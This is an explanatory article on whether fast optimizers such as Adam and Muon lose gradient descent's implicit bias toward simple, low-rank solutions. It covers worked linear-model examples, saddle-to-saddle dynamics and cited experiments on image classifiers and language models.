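# Do faster optimizers lose the implicit biases of gradient descent?

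## What is an optimizer's implicit bias?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, and an optimizer is the rule that uses the network's current errors to update the weights. For most networks, a great many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well. The optimizer partly determines which of these settings training reaches, even though the stated objective doesn't favour one over another. Researchers call this effect the optimizer's implicit bias. The basic results come from exact theory on linear models, supported by controlled experiments on image classifiers. Evidence from large language models is much more recent.

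### From gradient to update

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, for example half the squared error added up over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent (GD) moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

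new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, set by hand, that scales the step. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same formula to the gradient of a small random batch of examples. They often add momentum, which includes a fraction of the previous step in each new one, so that movement builds up in directions where successive gradients keep the same sign and partly cancels where the sign alternates.

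GD and SGD apply one learning rate to every weight. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, which in effect gives each weight its own. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one weight's gradients are consistently a hundred times larger than another's, the division removes the factor of a hundred. A weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at most, whatever the scale of its gradient, and by less if the gradient keeps changing sign. On the first step, the averages contain only one gradient and its square, so the gradient's size cancels and Adam uses only its sign.

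### Why many solutions fit equally well

If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and has a single lowest point, every optimizer that minimises it arrives at the same weights, and optimizers can differ only in how fast they get there. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have come to think about neural networks in the same way, and therefore judge new optimizers mainly by speed.

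The picture fails for networks for two reasons. First, their losses are not convex, so there are separate minima, and optimizers that take different paths can end in different ones. Second, networks usually have more weights than the data can determine. This second problem can occur even when the loss is convex. A linear model with more weights than independent training examples has infinitely many exact solutions, and its loss is shaped like a trough with a flat floor.

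Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how much freedom real networks have in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced the training labels with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on test pictures. When trained on the true labels, with no penalty on the weights or other means of discouraging overfitting, the same network again reached 100% in training and got 86% of the test pictures right. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. A large enough network could therefore have weights that fit all the true training labels but get every test picture wrong. SGD did not find such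 weights, even though they would also give perfect training accuracy.

Good test performance also depends on the architecture. In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network, also trained with SGD and without those devices, fitted the training data perfectly but classified only 52% of the test images correctly. The difference between 52% and 86% comes from the architecture. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, note the conventional view that implicit regularization arises from an optimizer in combination with a model, which fits these numbers well. Isolating the optimizer's contribution requires holding the model and data fixed and changing only the update rule.

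### An example with two weights

The smallest case fits on a page. A model has two weights, a and b, and multiplies them by two input numbers. There is one training example, with input (2, 1) and correct output 5, so a perfect fit requires

2a + b = 5.

The solutions form a line. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b in any solution gives another perfect fit. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and training starts at a = b = 0.

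The gradient is (2a + b − 5) × (2, 1). The bracket is the current error, which shrinks during training, but the direction (2, 1) never changes, so GD can only move along it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875). Each step halves the error, and the weights converge to **(2, 1)**.

Suppose we instead update the weights using only the signs of the gradient's entries. Both entries are negative until the fit is exact, so both weights rise by equal amounts and the path runs along (1, 1). It meets the line of solutions at the point (a, a) where 3a = 5, which is **(5/3, 5/3)**, provided the steps shrink near the end to avoid overshooting.

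Both models have zero training loss, but on the new input (1, −1), GD's solution predicts 2 − 1 = 1 and the sign-based solution predicts 0. More training cannot remove this disagreement, because neither model has any training error left to correct.

Adam behaves here like the sign rule. The gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, so Adam's running estimate of its size is also twice as large, and dividing each gradient by its estimate gives both weights equal steps. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved a general version for linear least squares. If some solution has weights of equal magnitude with the signs of the first gradient step, then Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp converge to it from zero. With a single equation, such a solution exists unless an input is zero.

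*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for linear models with losses of this type, GD reaches the solution nearest to its starting point in straight-line distance. From (0, 0) that is (2, 1), and from (0, 3) it would be (0.8, 3.4). The learning rate and batch size don't affect the result, and neither does momentum when training starts from zero.

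Gunasekar and colleagues showed that other optimizers do not always have such a simple rule, even when straight-line distance is replaced with a distance that matches the optimizer. For some update rules, the endpoint depends on the learning rate, and even infinitely small steps do not lead to the nearest solution in the matching distance. In deep networks, more settings matter. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) lists learning rate, batch size, momentum and the rescaling of gradients as influences on the path that training takes. Strictly speaking, then, an "optimizer's bias" is the bias of an optimizer with particular settings on a particular model.

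### Inductive bias, implicit bias and simplicity bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learner needs one, since the data in the example leave the answer for (1, −1) completely open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes a bias that restricts which functions a learner can express, as an architecture can, from a bias that favors some of the expressible functions over others.

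*Implicit bias* is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimizer and does not appear in the loss. If the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the resulting preference for small weights is explicit. GD's preference for (2, 1), the nearest solution, is implicit because no term in the loss favors that solution and the preference follows from the direction of the gradients.

*Simplicity bias* can mean a tendency to learn simple functions first or a tendency to end training at them. A network might learn simple structure early and then learn everything else, so the function it ends at may not be simple. Much of the disagreement about fast optimizers concerns the order of learning, and results about the order don't necessarily apply to the final weights.

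### What "simple" can mean

The word "simple" has at least three technical meanings in this literature. Under two of them, different solutions of the two-weight model count as simple, and the sign-based solution can arguably be called simple too.

| Weights (a, b) | Sense in which the solution is simple | Prediction on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | smallest norm: the least sum of squared weights | 1 |
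| (5/2, 0) | fewest features: it ignores the second input | 2.5 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | one value serves for both weights | 0 |

*Small norm* is the notion of simplicity that suits GD on linear models. *Reliance on few features* is about which properties of the input affect the output. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each sufficed to predict the label. The trained networks still classified perfectly when the complex features were randomised, but did no better than chance when the simple feature was randomised. They had thus ignored the complex features, even though these were just as predictive. As for the last row of the table, Wilson and colleagues describe their equal-magnitude solution as "far simpler than the one obtained by gradient methods", so either solution can be called simple.

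The third meaning is *low rank*, a property of matrices. A layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and a perpendicular direction by a factor of 1, and these factors are its singular values. Every matrix sends some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1, so a layer with these weights multiplies one direction of its input by 0.

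Rank counts nonzero singular values regardless of their size, so a matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.001 has rank 2. Effective rank takes their relative sizes into account. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum, where entropy measures how evenly the resulting shares are spread. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 2, which falls toward 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

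Razin and Cohen used a 2-by-2 matrix to show that a solution can't always have both the lowest rank and the smallest norm. The matrix has rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), and training fixes every entry except w. At w = 0 the norm is smallest, with squared entries that add up to 2, but both singular values equal 1, so the effective rank is 2, the highest possible. At w = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the effective rank falls to about 1.06, but the sum of squares rises to 102.

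They then proved what GD does when this matrix is represented as a product of two or more weight matrices (a deep linear network) and GD takes infinitely small steps from a suitably balanced start. The determinant of the product (top left times bottom right, minus the other two entries multiplied together) keeps its initial sign, which is positive half the time under common random starts. Every exact solution has determinant −1, so a run that starts with a positive determinant cannot reach one. Near a perfect fit, such a run must keep w times the bottom-right entry above roughly 1, so the absolute value of w grows without limit as that entry shrinks to zero. Every norm then goes to infinity, and the effective rank tends to 1. This refutes the idea that GD's bias in such networks is always a preference for small norm, but the proof covers one carefully built problem and does not establish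 that GD minimises rank everywhere.

Another difficulty with all three meanings is that the verdict depends on how one writes the problem down. Suppose one records the second input of the two-weight model in units a tenth as large, so that 1 becomes 10. GD from zero then reaches a solution of about (0.1, 4.8) in the old units, and its prediction on (1, −1) changes from 1 to about −4.7, although only the units have changed. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this dependence part of a broader criticism. Classical learning theory has proofs that a small enough *class* of models generalises reliably, whereas the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an *individual* model, for which the group knows of no comparable theorem. The nearest candidates, guarantees for models that compress well, are tight only if the data have compressible structure. Consistent with this criticism, Zhang and colleagues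 found that preprocessing images of handwritten digits raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its test error. It therefore seems safer to treat a simplicity bias as an assumption about the task that may or may not hold.

### New data and changed conditions

Whether an optimizer's implicit bias helps depends on the inputs the model will face. Generalisation usually means accuracy on new data from the same source as the training examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation means accuracy on data from a different source. In the two-weight model, if every future input is a multiple of (2, 1), all solutions on the line give identical predictions, so the choice of optimizer doesn't matter. It does matter for an input such as (1, −1), which points in a direction the training data never covered. Real test sets usually contain some such directions even when the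 source stays the same, as the image experiments show, but a change of source can make them decisive.

Trouble typically comes from spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in use. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the examples of a scanner's imprint on medical images and the background in photographs of birds. A classifier that relies on the background may do very well on new photographs from the same collection but fail on birds photographed elsewhere. A preference for simple features does harm if the background is the simpler cue and helps if the bird is. The theory in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as training examples accumulate, once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. The paper's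 networks did this on a partly synthetic benchmark.

These distinctions matter for a current dispute about Muon, a fast optimizer that gives all directions of a weight matrix's update about equal strength. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that Muon gains its speed by giving up gradient descent's tendency to learn simple structure first, while Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, find that the noise of small batches can restore that order. Do fast optimizers such as Adam and Muon lose this tendency, and if so, does generalisation get worse or better? If the answer varies with the optimizer and the task, should comparisons cover the solutions each optimizer tends to find as well as its speed?

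## Why does gradient descent learn simple structure first?

In a two-layer network, each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. If all the weights start small, the gradients are small too, and any part of the solution that has grown a little then grows faster. During this phase, the network learns strong patterns in the data much faster than weak ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics exactly for linear networks, and their central equation takes only a few lines to derive.

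### The two-layer linear case

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by a second. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the data influence training under squared error only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular values of this matrix measure the strength of independent components of the data, each of which links one direction of the input to one direction of the output. A perfectly trained network reproduces every component at its target strength s.

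Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights for which the components do not interfere with one another. In effect, each component then has one weight p in the first layer and one weight q in the second. The network's current strength for that component is a = pq, and the component contributes ½(s − pq)² to the loss. The slope of this expression is −q(s − pq) with respect to p and −p(s − pq) with respect to q. GD with very small steps therefore follows

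dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where one unit of time is one divided by the learning rate, counted in steps. By the product rule, a changes at the rate (p² + q²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal ("balanced"), their equations are identical, so they stay equal and p² + q² is just 2a. Hence

**da/dt = 2a(s − a).**

The factor (s − a) is the error that remains, and the factor 2a comes from having two layers. While a is tiny, the equation is close to da/dt = 2sa, so a grows exponentially at the rate 2s. Exponential growth from a very small number looks like no growth at all for some time, then becomes a steep rise, and finally levels off as a approaches s. Solving the equation for the time at which a component reaches half its target, from an initial strength a₀, gives

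t = ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / 2s.

If two components have targets s = 4 and s = 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its target at t ≈ 1.04 and the weaker one at t ≈ 3.45.

| Time | Strong component, share of target | Weak component, share of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.28 |
| 1.037 | 50% | 0.8% | 2.49 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% | 0.45 |
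| 3.453 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0.001 |

When one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns them almost entirely one after the other. The weak component is still less than 1% learned when the strong one is half learned.

This result depends on the second layer. A single layer of weights can express the same functions, but without the factor 2a its equation is da/dt = s − a, so every component reaches half its target at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, regardless of its strength. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, therefore describe the single-layer model as learning its components simultaneously. This is only roughly true when the inputs have unequal variances. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) gives a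 formula showing that GD on one layer learns high-variance directions faster. In the paper's example, where three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the slowest component takes a little under twice as long as the fastest, but every component starts rising at the first step, with no plateau.

### Plateaus, saddle points and rank

Between t = 1.6 and t = 2 the loss in the example barely moves, from 0.48 to 0.45. By then the strong component is almost fully learned and the weak one has hardly changed, so the weights are close to a point where the strong component is exactly right and the weak one has p = q = 0. The slopes for p and q are both zero there, because each has the other weight as a factor. This is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The loss there is 0.5. Moving p and q both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490,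 while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. The plateau at the start of training has the same cause, except that both components are then near zero.

If p and q started at exactly zero, GD would stay at the saddle forever. From a small positive start, it passes close to the saddle, slows down and then escapes. Saxe and colleagues note that, in these linear networks, every point of zero gradient except the best achievable fit is a saddle, so GD can slow down for a long time but can't get stuck in a worse minimum.

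Each saddle in the sequence has a higher rank than the one before. Near the first saddle, the product of the two weight matrices is almost zero. Near the second, it has one component of noticeable size, and at the end it has two. The exact rank of the product is 2 from the beginning, so it doesn't show this progression. Effective rank doesn't fully capture it either, because it ignores overall size. It starts at 2, drops to about 1.03 when the strong component is half learned, and ends at 1.65.

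Gidel and colleagues studied the limit in which the initial weights shrink towards zero. They measured time in units proportional to the logarithm of that shrinkage, because the wait before each component is learned grows at the same rate. In this limit each learning curve becomes a step, and a component with strength s jumps from zero to its full value at rescaled time 1/s. Between jumps, the network equals the best fit possible at its current rank. GD with small initial weights therefore reaches the best rank-1 fit, then the best rank-2 fit, and so on, even though nothing restricts the rank. If several components have equal strength, they are learned together and the rank rises by more than one.

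Gidel and colleagues also proved a version for GD with steps of ordinary size. The learning rate must stay below limits that depend on the strengths and the gaps between them. For strengths of 4 and 1, any rate under 1/8 is small enough.

### How much depends on a small start

The simple-first order depends on the scale of the initial weights as well as on gradient descent. A component takes roughly 2.2/s units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its target, however small the initial weights are, but the wait before the rise lengthens as a₀ shrinks. If both components start at 0.000001, the strong one reaches half its target at time 1.90 and the weak one at 6.91, and the weak component is still below 0.01% of its target when the strong one is half learned. If both start at 0.1, the weak component has already reached 22% by that stage. If both start at 0.5, the weak component is at half its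 target before training begins, so there is hardly any order to observe.

The theory also makes two assumptions that don't hold in practice, that inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the initial weights are aligned with the data. Gidel and colleagues replaced the first with a weaker condition, that the correlations among inputs share their main directions with the correlations between inputs and outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured a departure from this weaker condition of about 0.03 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for small ImageNet photographs, compared with a departure of about 0.7 from the original assumption in all three. Saxe and colleagues checked whether their formula still works without the second assumption, and found that it closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. A network with a tanh non-linearity, which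 flattens large values, also followed the curves reasonably well, though they tested one synthetic dataset of 32 input patterns and expected the agreement to depend on the problem.

### Saddles in other architectures

Practical networks are not linear, so rank alone cannot describe what they learn. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes counting the units a network effectively uses. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer. Attention heads let each position in a sequence use information from the others. In a linear network, the count of effective units reduces to the rank. In a network of ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, it corresponds to the number of kinks in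 the function the network computes.

A wide network can compute any function that a narrower one can. If we start with the best solution for a network with one neuron and add a second neuron with all its weights at zero, the function doesn't change. For common kinds of neuron the gradient is still zero, so the narrow network's solution is also a stationary point of the wider network. It is usually a saddle, because using the second neuron would lower the loss. GD also preserves certain relations between weights. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. A network with a hundred neurons can therefore behave like a network with one or two for as long as such relations approximately hold.

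These two facts are theorems that also cover deep networks, but they do not explain why training should pass close to the saddles. Yedi Zhang and colleagues analysed two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments, and found two causes. In linear networks, the data separate the components, as in the worked example. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax step, the separation comes from random differences in the initial weights. Growth there roughly follows dv/dt = v², which magnifies small leads. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still below 0.04.

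They tested predictions from this difference in simulations. Giving all the components of the data equal strength removed the intermediate plateaus in linear networks, but only shortened them in linear attention. Adding heads also shortened the attention plateaus, because the random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Dragutinović and colleagues likewise derive that linear attention trained with GD learns one head at a time, on a task where the model must infer a linear rule from examples in its input.

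The same theory shows when learning should not happen in stages. A tanh network with small initial weights first develops nearly rank-one weights, but these do not keep it equivalent to a one-neuron network, so later stages need not follow. Large random initial weights also generally remove the stages, but large low-rank initial weights do not, so small initial weights are sufficient in the linear case but not necessary. At intermediate scales the plateaus fade, but the simulated networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

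The proven results for deeper ReLU networks are narrower. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the escape from the first saddle, at zero weights. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. That guarantees a factor of only 2 at the sixteenth layer, which supports a low-rank tendency but falls far short of the distinct steps in the linear case. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) shows that, for a class of target functions that depend on a few of the inputs, two-layer networks trained with a modified SGD learn the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. Training time depends on the largest group of new inputs that the network must learn together.

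### What image classifiers learn first

The theory concerns simplified models, but image classifiers trained with SGD learned in a similar order in two sets of controlled experiments. The two sets used different measures of simplicity, neither of which was rank.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They took the information that the network's predictions carry about the labels and subtracted what remains once the linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference is the information that the two have in common. In one task, they trained a convolutional network to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network matched the accuracy of the best linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted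 for 80% of the network's information about the labels. An artificial classifier with the same accuracy but random errors accounted for 31%.

The overlap did not shrink even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. SGD had added more complicated structure while keeping the linear part. Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with smaller convolutional networks and saw the same progression, though less sharply. A six-layer network accounted for 72% of the large network's information at the corresponding stage, compared with 40% for a classifier of equal accuracy that made random errors.

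The gap between 80% and 31% probably overstates how special linearity is. Several linear classifiers perform equally well on the five-against-five task, and the experimenters picked the one that best matched the network. They had no such choice with the artificial classifier, whose errors were random. The high overlap still shows that some linear classifier closely matches the network, which was not guaranteed in advance. The network's decision boundary need not be a straight line early on, however, because it can be complicated where there are few images.

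Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, simplified the data instead of the classifier. They built imitations of CIFAR-10 that kept some statistical properties of the images and discarded others. The simplest set contained random images that matched the average and pairwise pixel correlations of each class but had no other structure. Image-generating networks produced two more sets, each more realistic than the last. They trained a ResNet18 from the same initial weights on each set and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

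For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation did as well on real images as the one trained on them. With batches of 128 images, that is about an eighth of one pass through the data. With the better imitations, the agreement lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network trained on real images therefore seems to use averages and pairwise correlations first and finer structure only later. The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer, which is some evidence that it extends to attention with its usual non-linearity.

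They also repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so its initial weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster and ended up more accurate, but it still went through the same sequence. The order in this network therefore cannot come only from small initial weights escaping a saddle at zero.

What a network learns can also grow more complex by one of the two measures but not the other. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron whose decision boundary stays straight throughout training. The function never becomes more complex, but the neuron first uses class averages, then correlations, then higher-order statistics. Frequency is another measure of simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that networks often fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones.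 The image experiments agree with the linear theory that learning moves from simple to complex structure, but they do not confirm that deep classifiers add one singular value, or one unit, at a time.

### Does the simplicity come from the architecture?

Nakkiran and colleagues state that an arbitrary learning algorithm would not behave this way. But their main experiments, like those of Refinetti and colleagues, used only SGD, so they cannot separate the optimizer's contribution from the network's. A rival explanation is that the architecture is mainly responsible. According to 2021 research summarised in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), solutions with short descriptions occupy a large share of the space of possible weights, so networks are more likely to find them. If so, any reasonable method that fits the training data should tend to arrive at a simple solution, and GD itself would explain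 little of the preference for simplicity.

One can test this by removing the optimizer. Guess and Check draws all the weights at random, keeps them if they fit the training data, and otherwise draws again. It uses no gradients and follows no training path, so any good generalisation must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. The claim that it generalises about as well as GD is called the volume hypothesis, because it implies that solutions that generalise well fill far more of the weight space than those that don't.

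The experiments conflict. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check matched GD and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, Guess and Check did worse than GD, most clearly in wide networks, and extra width helped only GD.

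Guess and Check is only practical on very small training sets, which seriously limits this whole line of work. If a random network had an independent one-in-two chance of matching each label, fitting 10 labels would take about a thousand draws and fitting 50 would take about 10¹⁵. A bias towards simple functions improves those odds on structured data, but the method is still impractical for training sets of ordinary size. It therefore seems hard to conclude much about large networks from such tests, whatever their results.

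Alexander and colleagues also studied the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, as a deep linear network does. They proved that Guess and Check gets *worse* with width, until it does no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product become independent random numbers, so getting the measured part right gives no information about the rest. An earlier theorem, which they cite, shows that GD from small initial weights does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case. So in some cases GD succeeds where the architecture alone does not.

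Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices makes the product's largest singular value outgrow the others, so the product comes close to rank 1. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the true matrix has rank 1, the chance that Guess and Check fails shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the depth. Here the architecture creates a bias toward low rank without an optimizer, though the proof relies on a true matrix that fits this bias perfectly.

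The experiments used 5-by-5 matrices, 15 measurements and eight runs per setting, and they followed the same pattern in both directions. Even at this size, they left out ReLU networks because Guess and Check needed too many draws. The width theorem also excludes ReLU, and it fixes in advance how closely the weights must fit the data. The results refute the volume hypothesis as a general rule for wide networks of this type, but they don't show which explanation dominates in an image classifier or a language model.

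Guess and Check can only provide evidence about final solutions, because its draws are independent and involve no order of learning. The order is clearer in the linear case, where it depends on both the architecture and the optimizer. Removing one of the two layers eliminates the stages, even though GD and the set of possible functions stay the same. Keeping both layers but replacing GD with Spectral GD also eliminates them, because all the components then grow at the same speed.

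## How do Adam and Muon train faster, and do they keep the simple-first order?

GD takes its largest steps where the gradient is largest. Adam evens out the steps across individual weights, and Muon does so across the directions of a weight matrix, so both can make faster progress where gradients are small. In linear models, evening out the steps also makes Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon, learn all the components of the data together. Adam's effect on the order is harder to determine because it depends on how each component is spread over the individual weights. The evidence on speed comes from language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, but for order there is only exact theory on linear models and a few small experiments.

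### The update rules

For a weight w with gradient g, every step of Adam computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√v

where η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly the two averages forget old gradients. Implementations also add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and scale up both averages early in training because they start at zero. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, Adam reduces to the sign rule from the two-weight example.

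Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, makes use of the matrix structure. For a layer with gradient matrix G, it keeps two running sums,

L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG

(Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped), and updates the weights by

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

The factors on either side of G are preconditioners, matrices that rescale the gradient before the update. When L and R contain only the current gradient, they equal GGᵀ and GᵀG, whose singular values are the squares of those of G. Each preconditioner then divides every singular value of G by its square root, so together they divide each singular value by itself. The update keeps the directions of G but gives them all a strength of 1. Researchers call this orthogonalization.

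Inverse fourth roots of large matrices are expensive to compute. Muon, the work of Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, keeps a single momentum matrix and orthogonalizes it directly:

M ← μM + G

W ← W − η orth(M)

The obvious way to compute orth(M) is a singular value decomposition, which finds the singular values and their directions explicitly, after which one can set the values to 1. This is too slow to repeat for every matrix at every step. Muon instead uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, and AI chips do these very quickly. The method relies on the fact that XXᵀX has the same directions as X, but with each singular value cubed. Replacing X with

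1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

therefore turns each singular value x into 1.5x − 0.5x³, even though the computation never finds x itself. Repeating the step drives any value between 0 and √3 towards 1.

If a momentum matrix has singular values 10 and 0.1, Muon first divides it by its overall size, which leaves about 1 and 0.01. The cubic would need 11 repetitions to lift 0.01 above 0.7, so Muon uses a steeper polynomial, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, and applies it five times. The weak singular value goes from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The strong one rises and falls and also ends at 0.70, so the factor of 100 between them is gone.

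The steeper polynomial makes the values scatter around 1 instead of converging to it. The blogger lucaslingle notes in *AdamW or Muon?* that they generally lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Very weak directions also stay weak. A direction that starts out a ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest one ends at only about 0.05. Spectral GD simplifies Muon by dropping the momentum and orthogonalizing the gradient exactly.

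### One problem, three norms

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, showed that GD, Adam and Shampoo all solve the same problem once their running averages are switched off. Each picks the update Δ that minimises

⟨G, Δ⟩ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

The first term multiplies matching entries of G and Δ and adds them up, which gives the change in the loss that the current gradient predicts. The second term penalizes large updates, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The optimizers differ only in the norm ‖Δ‖ they use to measure the size of an update.

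With the ordinary straight-line length, the penalty is the sum of the squares of each weight's movement, so the best update is proportional to the gradient, as in GD. If the norm is instead the largest entry of Δ, then once one weight has moved by 0.01, every other weight can also move by 0.01 without increasing the penalty. The best update therefore moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is sign descent, which is Adam without its averages. If the norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of Δ, every direction can move as far as the strongest one without increasing the penalty, and the best update is the orthogonalized gradient of Shampoo and Muon.

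For a gradient with singular values 10 and 0.1, GD moves 100 times farther along the first direction than along the second, while exact orthogonalization moves equally far along both. Adam does not necessarily behave like Muon here. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and its strong direction is spread evenly over all four entries.

| Update rule | Norm | Rows of the update (up to sign and scale) | Movement along strong and weak directions |
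|---|---|---|---|
| GD | straight-line length | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Sign descent (simplified Adam) | largest entry | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Spectral GD (simplified Muon) | largest singular value | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Sign descent equalises the entries here, and in doing so removes the weak direction from the update altogether. It is more lopsided than GD.

One argument for the spectral norm is a bound that Bernstein and Newhouse proved for a linear model with squared error and inputs of a fixed length. The loss after an update is at most the loss predicted by the gradient plus a multiple of the squared spectral norm of the update, and spectral descent minimises this upper limit. They also say that existing optimizers choose their norms somewhat arbitrarily, and that layers with different roles should have different norms. Practitioners partly follow this advice, since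 they normally use Muon only for the matrices inside the network and AdamW for the embedding (the table that turns words into vectors) and the output layer.

### Why even steps can be faster

Suppose the loss is ½(10x² + 0.1y²), training starts at x = y = 1, and x and y are the diagonal entries of a weight matrix with zeros elsewhere. The gradient at the start has singular values 10 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, GD brings x to 0 in one step but reduces y only from 1 to 0.99, and y needs 69 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate can't speed up y much, because above 0.2 x would overshoot by more at every step.

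Spectral GD with the same learning rate moves both entries by 0.1 per step, so both reach zero after ten steps. GD reduces the loss much faster at first, removing 99% of it in one step, but then becomes very slow. Sign descent performs the same as Spectral GD in this example because each direction coincides with one weight.

Deep networks also have plateaus near saddle points, where GD's steps shrink with the gradient. Orthogonalization discards the gradient's size but keeps its directions, so Spectral GD takes steps of normal size unless the gradient is exactly zero.

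### Measured speed-ups

Jordan and colleagues report that Muon cut the record time for training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 chip, and improved the speed record for matching the small version of the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. Larger claims soon followed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists eight optimizers, including Muon, whose developers or users claimed they train language models twice as fast as AdamW, and a ninth claimed to be three times as fast.

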